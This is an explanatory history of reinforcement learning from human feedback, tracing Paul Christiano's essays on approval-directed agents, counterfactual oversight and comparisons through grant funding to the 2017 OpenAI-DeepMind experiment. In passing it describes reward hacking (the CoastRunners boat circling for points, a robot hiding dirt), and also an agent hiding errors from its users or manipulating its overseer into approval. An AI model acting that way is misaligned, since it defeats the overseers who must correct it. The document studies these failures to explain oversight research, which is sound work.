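# How learning from human feedback went from Paul Christiano's essays to practice at OpenAI and DeepMind

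## The method, the people and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two outputs at a time and choose the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train the language models it sold to developers and, at the end of that year, the chatbot ChatGPT.

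Paul Christiano had argued for training of this general kind since 2014, when he was a doctoral student writing essays on a blog. In June 2017, he and five co-authors at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind showed that it worked on video games and simulated robots. The chatbot came eight years after the first essays, and in that time the work gained grant money, computers, more researchers, paid workers and eventually customers.

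### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game. After each action, the environment returns an observation (in a game, what is now on the screen) and a number called the reward. The part of the agent that chooses what to do in each situation is called its policy. Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, and an algorithm then repeatedly adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Whoever sets up the training only has to supply the reward, not instructions for how to play, and what the agent ends up doing depends on that reward.

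The reward for an Atari game is easy to specify because the game already keeps score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that the recent successes of RL had all come from problems where the reward was easy to specify. They gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard. A robot's reward has to be a formula over its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. A programmer can write an approximate reward, but the robot then learns to satisfy the approximation even where it differs from the intended task.

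The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although the agent's boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players did.

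The agent succeeded in reinforcement learning terms, because it found a better way to earn the reward than racing. DeepMind (2020) later explained the fault in terms of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it has something to learn from before it first succeeds. These intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best, and in this case circling the lagoon earned more than finishing the race. A bonus based on the boat's position on the course, gained by moving forward and lost by moving back, would have added up to zero over a full circle, so this particular reward could be fixed, at least by someone who had already seen it fail.

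Clark and Amodei suggested more general solutions. The agent could imitate people racing, train on many similar games to get a sense of what the goal usually is, or have people evaluate its behaviour. They thought a very small amount of evaluation might have kept the boat from going in circles. Imitation needs a person who can do the task, which is a problem for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one, for example. Evaluation only needs a person who can recognise when the task is done well, and anyone who watched the boat for ten seconds would have rated it poorly.

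### RLHF in three steps

An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can grade all of it. RLHF therefore trains a second network to stand in for the human grader.

1. The policy produces some behaviour, and a person looks at two samples of it and says which is better. Each such judgment is a comparison.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, trains on the comparisons until it tends to give the higher score to whichever sample the person preferred.
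3. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score in the place where a hand-written reward would have gone.

The cycle then repeats, because the improving policy does things that people have not yet judged. They compare new samples, and the reward model trains on those too. The method saves a lot of human effort. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

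The same three basic steps apply to a language model, but the samples are pieces of text instead of video clips, typically two answers to the same request. The policy also starts from a base model rather than at random. A base model is a network that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, so RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of data.

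A reward model estimates what people prefer, and a policy can exploit errors in that estimate much as the boat exploited the targets. The method's success therefore depends a good deal on how well people judge the policy's behavior and on whether the trainers keep asking for their judgments.

Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and described their own contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Academics had already worked on learning a reward from human preferences, on smaller problems, before the laboratories took up the idea.

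### The people and the two laboratories

Four researchers recur throughout this report. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how and when a program can learn from data, in 2017. He went on to OpenAI and eventually ran its language-model alignment team, according to Filan's introduction to their interview on the podcast AXRP. Alignment, in Christiano's usage, means getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, had moved from physics to Baidu and then Google, and later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic. Jan Leike worked on the DeepMind side of the 2017 experiment. In 2021, by then at OpenAI, he took over the team that Christiano was leaving. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started the larger team that applied RLHF to language models, and later left for DeepMind. Because people moved between the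 two laboratories in both directions, it is hard to treat either one's use of the method as an independent discovery.

In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit about eighteen months old, with some 55 staff. In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei named the main donors as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. Wiblin said OpenAI had $1 billion available, but Amodei did not give a figure for the budget. The safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks.

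DeepMind belonged to Google, so it did not depend on donors. Amodei thought the two laboratories had much the same research agenda, reinforcement learning across many environments, and a similar concern with safety. OpenAI was smaller and, he said, hired more selectively. The two competed in some respects, but their safety researchers worked together. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), published on DeepMind's website, Leike, Martic and Legg presented the experiment as the first results of a continuing collaboration. DeepMind followed it in November 2018 with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a longer-term research plan based on reward models.

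### A timeline, 2014 to 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Christiano posts an essay proposing "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action a human overseer would rate highest |
| July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, announces research grants to 37 teams; Christiano's project is one of them |
| 2015 | Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI |
| July 2016 | Amodei joins OpenAI |
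| March 2017 | The grantmaker Open Philanthropy announces $30 million for OpenAI |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish their joint experiment on learning from human comparisons |
| November 2018 | DeepMind researchers publish their plan for reward modelling |
| 2019 | Irving's team at OpenAI completes its first RLHF project on language models |
| 2020 | OpenAI publishes a follow-up in which a language model learns to write better summaries |
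| Early 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI; Leike takes over the team |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT, a family of models trained with RLHF, the default for its paying customers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

### What counts as mainstream, and what might explain it

The word "mainstream" covers three separate achievements, and they did not happen together.

Three signs would show that the method had reached practice. The first is a convincing demonstration. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A demonstration had to change their minds about the cost, on problems they took seriously. The second is routine use of RLHF in the models that ordinary customers get, which began about five years after the 2017 experiment. The third is adoption by other laboratories,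 which train their own systems this way for their own reasons. Adoption is the most telling sign but also the easiest to overcount, because some of these laboratories employed people who had learned RLHF at OpenAI.

Five inputs could account for this progress: grants, compute, colleagues, paid human labellers and a route to users.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists Christiano among the recipients of about $7 million in grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy, which Fortune (2015) reported on 1 July. Compute is the processing power used in training. Colleagues are the researchers and engineers who could build what Christiano had only described. The labellers are the people who make the comparisons; Christiano and colleagues thanked four of their contractors by name in 2017. A route to users is a way for people outside the laboratory to use the model,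 such as a paid service for programmers or a chat window. It also gives the laboratory a commercial reason to care whether users like the answers.

These inputs overlap, and grants are the hardest to separate from the rest. In 2017 OpenAI was funded by donations, so its donors indirectly paid for Christiano's computers and his colleagues' salaries. Open Philanthropy (2017), since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in general support over three years, and wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership and not simply from the money. A grant to Christiano for his own research is different from a grant to the organisation that later employed him, and evidence that one mattered is not evidence about the other.

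The question is which of the five inputs each achievement depended on, and how much counterfactual impact each input had. An input's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This includes when an achievement happened as much as whether it happened. Christiano thinks somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, though some of his critics are less sure. If he is right, the laboratories and the funders can take credit for RLHF arriving some months or years earlier, and for determining who developed it first.

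The best inside account of this history is a retrospective that Christiano published in 2023. He was there for most of it, and he is candid about what went wrong, including two schedules that he says were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Some people in AI safety had come to believe that work on RLHF did more harm than good by making AI more profitable, and he was also writing to explain why he still supported that work. Much of the story between 2017 and 2020, such as who suggested what and which prototypes failed, rests on what he remembered several years later.

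Published papers provide a check on dates and names, and funders' records on the sums given and the reasons for giving them. Where there is other evidence, Christiano's account holds up fairly well. He says Irving arrived at OpenAI in mid-2017, and in an interview published that July, Amodei told Wiblin that a new safety researcher, whom he didn't name, was due within weeks. But Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015, and his essay on approval-directed agents went up on 1 December 2014. He may not count that essay as being about RLHF, since it describes the broader idea of an agent that chooses its actions by predicting a person's approval, without specifying a training method.

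## What Christiano's essays proposed, 2014 to 2016

After posting *Approval directed agents* in December 2014, Christiano wrote dozens of short essays over the next two years on what he then called AI control and later called alignment. He listed 41 of them in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, apparently in the order he wrote them, and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The list has no dates, but *Efficient feedback* comes shortly before an essay in which he looks back on the year since his first post about approval, and *Optimizing with comparisons* comes shortly after it. Those two essays therefore probably date from around the end of 2015, which agrees with the year he later gave for his first post on RLHF.

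The essays contain designs and arguments but no experiments. They are evidence of how much of the method existed before anyone at a laboratory worked on it.

### Approval-directed agents

Most people writing about AI safety in 2014 assumed that advanced AI systems would pursue goals, and asked how to give them the right ones. Christiano had often defended that assumption himself. In *Approval directed agents* he explored an alternative, in which a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

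A goal-directed agent instead predicts each action's outcome and picks the action with the best result by its own measure, whether or not anyone would have endorsed it. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed program plays the move Hugh thinks is best. If Hugh is a poor player, the approval-directed program will lose games it could have won. Christiano accepted this limit. The agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, so the less capable of the two determines the quality of the decision.

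Christiano's main argument for such an agent was that it predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so he can oversee many agents at once without rating anything himself. It can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours for each decision, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. The ratings can cover much smaller choices too, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. A program that makes billions of such choices well could play much better than Hugh does. An agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, an idea that Christiano later developed into amplification.

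The main advantage Christiano stressed was that an approval-directed agent's mistakes are easier to correct. If Hugh, the overseer, feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves half-heartedly, somebody notices, and Hugh does better next time. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its users would stop it from reaching the goal if they knew. Goals can also lock in early design decisions, whereas an approval-directed agent in an unforeseen situation does whatever its overseer would approve of there, so nobody has to decide in advance.

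Rating actions also requires less of the overseer than rating outcomes. To rate a whole future, a person might have to answer questions about society and value that nobody has settled. To rate an action, the overseer needs roughly as much knowledge as the agent has. Christiano later gave the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the agent's information, not where the diamond actually is.

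Some objections in the essay concern whether the agent would end up pursuing goals anyway. To predict Hugh's ratings, the agent has to decide which calculations to run, and it might choose them because they serve the goal of predicting well. Christiano replied that the agent could also choose calculations by approval, running one because Hugh would rate that step highly. This seems to start an infinite regress, since working out what Hugh thinks of a step takes further steps. He answered that every program, including a goal-directed one, eventually reaches instructions that it simply carries out.

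The more serious problem is that Hugh makes mistakes. An agent that searches hard for the highest rating may find actions that Hugh misunderstands, or descriptions that manipulate him into approving. Christiano thought internal approval would prevent this, because Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. Some readers thought Hugh would just make the same errors when judging the agent's internal steps. They had a point, because the essay gives no method for building an agent whose internal steps all follow approval. RLHF doesn't provide one either. It trains a policy to maximize predicted approval, which is the version Christiano had warned about.

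In 2014 Christiano also had doubts about the kind of training that RLHF uses. Training a neural network means searching through many possible agents and keeping those that behave well in tests, which gives the developer little control over how the chosen agent works inside. An agent that earned approval in every test might not seek approval elsewhere. Evolution, similarly, selected people for reproduction, but people do not reliably maximise their number of children. By 2016 Christiano had added a note to the essay saying that he had changed his mind and now thought such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents. This change made deep reinforcement learning a more natural way to test his ideas.

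### Three ways to tell a machine what approval is

An agent needs a definition of Hugh's ratings to predict them. Christiano considered a system that understands ordinary language, which a programmer could simply ask how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours' thought. At the other extreme, he considered a system that understands only precise mathematical statements, so someone would have to write out Hugh's reflection as an algorithm.

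He also considered learning from examples, the version closest to RLHF. The agent keeps a model of approval<sub>T</sub>(a), the rating that Hugh would give action a at step T. At each step it takes the action with the highest estimated rating and records what it observes next. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, past or present, and the agent updates its model. Christiano called this the hardest of his cases. He was less comfortable with it, partly because someone other than Hugh might enter ratings, and would not have wanted to use it where much was at stake.

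Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, when it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If he instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for the detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent takes the detour. However, few people could reliably tell an action worth 0.995 from one worth 0.99, a difficulty Christiano returned to a year later.

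### Consulting a person on a sample of decisions

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano worked out how a real person might take part. People usually distinguish systems that run on their own, systems that do what a person tells them, and systems that a person watches and can override. He added a fourth, counterfactual oversight, in which the system seldom asks the person what to do but does what that person would have told it to do.

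Each time the system needs a decision, there is a small random chance, say 0.001 percent, that it sends the details to a person, who may take hours or days to reply. Whether or not it sends them, the system predicts what the person would reply if asked and acts on that prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult the person about ten times a day.

The scheme works because the coin toss is random, which makes the few cases the person sees a fair sample of all of them. If the system cannot foresee the toss, it cannot behave well only when someone will check. The person also does sometimes reply, so the system's predictions can be tested against real replies.

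The person has so few decisions to consider that they can think carefully about each one, even when the machine had to act within a second. The overseer could also be a group. Christiano even suggested a whole democracy, though he admitted this would have a few practical problems. The arrangement suits tasks whose aims are hard to write down. For example, a simple rule for buying assets might select one that a court is about to freeze. A system that predicts its overseer's objections could avoid the purchase even if nobody had written a rule about frozen assets.

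Christiano gave two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. First, an overseer who has nothing to do for years forgets how to do the job, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions from a whole warehouse of machines. Second, the system needs examples to learn from. A very capable AI might need hardly any, since it could guess from "please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker doesn't want them dropped. A weak one, like every system in 2015, would have to ask often.

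If predictions are good, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that the person would have made too. Christiano acknowledged that the arrangement does not protect against a system that has some reason to bypass people. He thought the predictor added one more possible failure to an already long list.

Christiano proposed that oversight continue for as long as the system is in use. RLHF also samples some of the system's behavior for people to judge and trains a model to predict their judgments, but usually only during training. After that, the policy acts without random checks or an overseer.

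### The cost of feedback

Having humans judge a sample of a system's decisions keeps costs low only if the system can learn from a small sample. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano identified the cost of human judgment as an important barrier to counterfactual oversight and to many practical projects in AI control.

In image recognition, researchers can label a collection of pictures once and train any number of models on it. This doesn't work when people judge what a system produces, because their judgments are about that system's outputs, and another system will produce different ones. A single system's outputs also change as it learns, so people have to keep judging them throughout training.

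Christiano's example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People usually trained such a system by writing a large set of answers for it to imitate. He thought this wasted most of what people know about good answers, because it treats every answer unlike the written one as worthless. It also holds the system to a human style. A machine might do best to use plain, formulaic language, or to admit that it doesn't know some piece of common sense, and it won't learn either habit from human examples. Real users will also ask follow-up questions that aren't in the training set.

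Feedback avoids these problems, because a person scores the answers that the system actually gives, but somebody has to read every one.

Christiano's remedy was to train an evaluator to predict the person's ratings, and to use its predictions to train the question-answering system, with both training in parallel. This is RLHF, in which the evaluator is called the reward model and the question-answering system is called the policy. Question answering is also the application that OpenAI would sell in 2022.

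In the essay, Christiano did not estimate how much labour an evaluator would save. He and his colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude to make deep reinforcement learning practical, and in theory it was far from obvious that an evaluator could do that. Christiano called the approach very straightforward "in some sense" but suspected that getting it to work well would be hard. He suggested two other ways to save labour, both standard research topics. The system could ask about the cases from which it would learn most (active learning), or it could combine a little human feedback with large amounts of other data.

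In the essay, Christiano wanted people to keep giving feedback because the system's answers would change. He did not discuss the policy learning to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In the 2017 experiment, he and his colleagues found that collecting feedback during training also prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

Christiano also had a strategic motive. He thought that more human involvement generally made AI systems easier to control, so making it cheaper would help safer designs compete. The expense was already holding up research. For example, nobody he knew of had trained a system on human judgments to explain its own decisions, and he thought cost was the main reason. Finally, he expected ordinary machine learning researchers to find the problem interesting for their own purposes. This was the easiest topic in these essays to take to a laboratory whose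 staff did not share his worries about advanced AI.

### Comparisons instead of scores

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano left open whether the evaluator should score each answer or say which of several is best. Someone has to revise the scoring scale as the system improves, because an answer that stands out among its early attempts may be one of the worst a month later. Comparisons avoid this problem because the meaning of "better" doesn't change.

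Christiano settled on comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*. He wrote that when he imagined giving ratings himself, the job felt really hard, because he had little sense of how good an option was without knowing the alternatives. For the system to keep making small improvements, a rater has to give slightly different scores to slightly different answers, consistently across thousands of them. Noise in the ratings easily swamps such small differences. Someone who sees two answers side by side can often pick the better one without difficulty.

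The essay defines a function C(a, a′), with values between −1 and 1, that is positive when a is better than a′ and negative when it is worse. Swapping the two options changes only the sign:

C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

Swapping the two options should only flip the sign of the judge's score, C. If the judge's answers depend on which option comes first, replacing C(a, a′) with ½[C(a, a′) − C(a′, a)] restores this rule. In the simplest case, the judge picks a winner, and C is always +1 or −1.

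To train a model on comparisons, Christiano proposed having it produce two answers independently. The algorithm treats the second as a fixed opponent and adjusts the model to make answers like the first win more often. Since both answers come from the same model, it is in effect playing against itself, as a chess program can. Christiano said this required only a very simple change to existing training procedures.

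If every answer has some value V, and C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), then training on comparisons leads to the answer with the highest value. But people's preferences can run in a circle. Suppose someone compares three explanations of how vaccines work in pairs, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. The explanations rank as follows on each criterion.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
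|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Explanation A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. None of the three is best, and no set of scores V can reproduce all three choices, because V(A) would have to be higher than V(B), V(B) higher than V(C), and V(C) higher than V(A).

Christiano's solution was to treat C as the payoff in a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Training then leads to the game's minimax equilibrium, if it settles down at all. This is the mixture of answers that does best against the opponent most damaging to it. Let the model give explanation A with probability p, B with probability q and C with probability r, and score each win as +1 and each loss as −1. Its average result is

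- r − q against an opponent that always gives A,
- p − r against one that always gives B,
- q − p against one that always gives C.

These three numbers add up to zero, so if any is positive, another must be negative, and an opponent can exploit that. For instance, a model that always gives A loses every time to C. The model is safe from every opponent only when all three numbers are zero, so at equilibrium p = q = r = 1/3, and it gives each explanation a third of the time.

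The strength of preferences can change the mixture. If C beat A by only half a point, and the other two wins still counted for a full point, the model would output A and C two fifths of the time each and B one fifth. A judge who only picks winners doesn't supply that information, but Christiano thought picking winners was fine for most of the uses he had in mind.

Christiano was satisfied with the equilibrium because no other answer reliably improves on the ones it contains. C beats A but loses to B, which A beats. It is less certain that training would reach the equilibrium. A model that mostly gives A can do better by shifting towards C, then B, then back to A, and a simple algorithm can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

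Christiano said the most important application was human feedback, where the evaluator would predict which of two outputs a person would prefer instead of predicting scores. He expected this to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad and most scores would be near the bottom of the scale. The 2017 algorithm adopted the comparisons but not the game, since its reward model gives each sample a single score and so cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

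### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and ALBA

In "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning" (2016), Christiano restated the problem of needing too much human feedback in a form that other researchers could work on without involving any people. The agent's performance depends on its reward in every episode, or complete run through a task, but it sees the reward in only a few of them. The obvious method is to learn only from those few, which is very slow. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if the agent saw the reward every time.

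An Atari game with its score hidden from the learning algorithm most of the time would make a good test, because the researcher knows the true score and can measure exactly how much hiding it hurts the agent's performance. One could train a model to predict the missing rewards, as in *Efficient feedback*. The agent could also find easily observed signs of reward and learn when to trust them. For example, a cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed inspection might learn that visible dirt usually predicts a bad result. If the inspectors look under the rug, the robot would gain nothing from sweeping dirt there. By June 2016, Christiano, Amodei and four co-authors had included the problem in a longer paper on AI safety.

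The proposals described so far rely on an overseer who can recognise a good answer. ALBA, also from 2016, was Christiano's proposal for the much harder case in which a person can no longer judge the system's work. He had written since 2014 that Hugh could have assistants, and in a more concrete version of the approval-directed design, an operator scores a small random share of actions with the help of as many AI assistants as needed. ALBA made the assistants part of a repeated training procedure.

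1. A person oversees the training of a first AI system, which is less capable than the person.
2. The person then works with several copies of that system. They might split a hard question into parts, give each copy a part and combine the results. This step is amplification, and the person and the copies together can judge work that the person could not judge alone.
3. The amplified overseer trains a second system, which is more capable than the first.
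4. Copies of the second system help the person oversee a third, and so on.

At each stage, the overseer only has to be somewhat more capable than the system being trained. Christiano had hoped for this kind of gradual scaling in *Approval directed agents*, where simple overseers would approve of better ones.

The argument depends on every round going well. When a person works with several AI systems that each do what the person wants, the team as a whole must do so too, and the next system must learn this from the team's judgments without picking up anything else. A small fault in an early system becomes part of the overseer for every later one. One critic doubted that it makes sense to call a system "still aligned" once its abilities extend to areas where nobody can say what good behaviour would be. Another found that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but never saw one version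 of the scheme that answered them all.

The overseer also needs the information the system has, because otherwise the overseer could approve a plan whose faults only that information would reveal. Christiano called this problem informed oversight. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, included it among the eight open problems in their research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), along with the problem of training systems to imitate people robustly. They thanked Christiano for seeding many of their initial ideas and named those two problems as strongly influenced by him. His essays had serious readers by then, but these were specialists in the safety of future AI, and their agenda was mostly theoretical.

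### From the essays to the 2017 algorithm

RLHF comes most directly from two of Christiano's less famous essays. *Efficient feedback* describes learning a reward model and training it alongside the agent, and *Optimizing with comparisons* describes collecting human judgments as comparisons. *Approval directed agents* supplied the aim of doing what an overseer would approve of, but not enough detail to build the 2017 system.

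Amplification was the larger plan, and RLHF was a component it needed. Each judgment from an amplified overseer takes the work of several AI systems as well as a person's time, so the plan could only be practical if a system could learn from a small number of such judgments. The sensible way to find out was to try first with ordinary people and tasks they could easily judge.

| Element of the 2017 algorithm | Essay that anticipated it | How close the essay came |
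|---|---|---|
| People judge what the system does instead of demonstrating the task | *Approval directed agents*, *Efficient feedback* | In 2014 the overseer rates single actions; in 2017 people judged short clips |
| People see only a small share of the behaviour | *Human in counterfactual loop*, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning" | Counterfactual oversight continues after training; in 2017 people gave feedback only during training |
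| A reward model predicts the judgments | *Efficient feedback* | The same idea, under the name "evaluator" |
| The reward model and the policy train at the same time | *Efficient feedback* | The same |
| People keep judging new behaviour | *Efficient feedback* | The same procedure, without the argument that it prevents exploitation of the reward model |
| Each judgment is a comparison of two samples | *Optimizing with comparisons* | The same |
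| Each sample gets a single reward score | *Optimizing with comparisons* | A special case; the essay's general method also handles circular preferences |

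## Grants, advisers and the path into OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote these essays. Above the list of essays on his blog, he placed the line "Supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute", and his post on ALBA cites a grant number.

### What $50,000 paid for

The award was one of 37 that the Future of Life Institute announced in July 2015. The institute's public record of it, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists Christiano as the investigator and $50,000 as the recommended amount. In the project summary, he proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if involved, the same idea as in *Human in counterfactual loop*.

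Christiano named two problems. The system might predict the operator wrongly and do harm, and the operator might have to oversee decisions too complex for anyone to reason about unaided. *Efficient feedback* and *Optimizing with comparisons* concern the first problem, since they are about learning to predict human judgments from a practical amount of data. ALBA is an attempt to solve the second. The grant's subject therefore matches his writing over the following year quite closely. He promised "concrete mechanisms", meaning designs, and did not offer to build or test a system.

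Christiano's award was small, as was the programme. The Future of Life Institute put the total for the round at about $7 million in its 2015 announcement, $7.1 million in its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), and $6.5 million on its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Christiano's share was between 0.7 and 0.8 percent of each total. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a strategic research centre. The other 36 averaged roughly $150,000, about three times what Christiano got. The institute also recommended $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work, which was more than it recommended for his project.

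Two later figures help show how much working time $50,000 could buy. About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme and was surprised at how little many of them cost. They averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student. In August 2017, Christiano was offering independent researchers $10,000 a month for full-time work (Christiano 2017, *Funding for alignment research*). At that rate, his own grant would have lasted five months. It could free some of a doctoral student's time for writing, but could not have paid a deep learning engineer for long, let alone the processors the engineer would need.

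The grant also came too late to explain some of Christiano's ideas. Most of the funded projects were due to start by September 2015, nine months after *Approval directed agents*. *Human in counterfactual loop* probably dates from the first half of 2015, since it is seventh on Christiano's list of 41 essays and *Efficient feedback* is 31st. In any case, the first-round proposals were in by about May, so Christiano had the idea of counterfactual oversight before he had the money. The essays closest to RLHF came later. *Efficient feedback* and *Optimizing with comparisons* were probably written in the first months of the grant, and the essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning and the ALBA post date from 2016.

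The assumption is therefore wrong about the essays that matter most for RLHF, although it is harder to tell how much the grant affected them. Christiano had already been writing about the same subjects for most of a year without it, and there is no sign that he would have stopped. The grant most likely led him to write somewhat more, or somewhat sooner.

The institute's own accounts of the work are brief. Its annual report has one clause on Christiano, stating that he considered how people can supervise increasingly powerful AIs. Davey (2016) went into more detail in *Supervising AI Growth*, an article for the institute's website. In Christiano's example there, a phone interrupts its owner's call with a reminder about a calendar event. The phone has done nothing like this before and can't tell whether it was a good idea, so it sends a transcript of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the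 owner about it and reports back. People then spend their time on the decisions where their feedback would reduce the system's uncertainty most. In October 2016, more than a year into the grant, Davey still described Christiano as a doctoral student. The work in the article was still theoretical, and Davey called Christiano's current project an "end-to-end description" of such a training process and its main technical problems.

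### How the grant money was divided

Elon Musk supplied about five sixths of the programme's money. He had pledged $10 million to the institute after its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the institute set aside $6 million of that for the first round, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published its reasoning that August in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It had followed the round closely and by about May had concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. The institute also had to pay out Musk's donation at $2 million a year for three years, so it would have struggled to spend the whole sum if it accepted any projects lasting only one or two years. The extra money solved this problem, and many applicants with short projects agreed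 to spread them over a longer period.

Howie Lempel, the programme officer in charge, reviewed the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who also sat on the review panel. In its later review of the grant, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten did advance, and Open Philanthropy believed they would not have done so without him. Four of the ten received grants. Open Philanthropy also estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, though it thought some of these might have been funded anyway if the institute had reduced the other awards. It did not name the projects in either group, and it is unknown whether Amodei's support or the extra money affected Christiano's award.

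GiveWell listed Christiano's project with projects led by Stuart Russell and Owain Evans as different approaches to having AI systems learn what people value, and thought that early attempts of this kind might be useful to later work. The field was small, and funders, advisers and applicants often knew one another. GiveWell disclosed a number of personal ties between its staff and the applicants, mostly without giving names. One applicant, for instance, was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

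GiveWell's complaint about the budgets matters more to the history of RLHF. On the advice of expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the sums hardly justified the work of applying. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small partly explained why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, though it had no chance to ask the people who withdrew.

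Turning Christiano's proposal into a working method two years later took deep learning, which was expensive. A programme of small academic grants could support someone thinking about the problem, but was poorly suited to funding the experiment. Open Philanthropy also hoped the programme would make safety research look more legitimate to AI researchers in neighbouring fields. It believed this had happened to some extent, but thought its own contribution was probably small, since the grant round would have gone ahead without it.

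### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Christiano's ideas reached machine learning researchers in a form much closer to their own work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways an AI system could cause accidents and proposed experiments on each. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, who worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

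"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It might have to work out what to throw away when it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). It might experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or take habits that were harmless in an office into a factory (distributional shift).

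Christiano's contribution to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is clearest in the section on scalable oversight. A footnote acknowledges that the discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent seldom sees its reward, draws heavily on one of his essays. The first remedy listed, training a model to predict the reward, is the one in *Efficient feedback*. Amodei and colleagues thought this might be "eminently feasible", because many reinforcement learning algorithms already contain a similar component.

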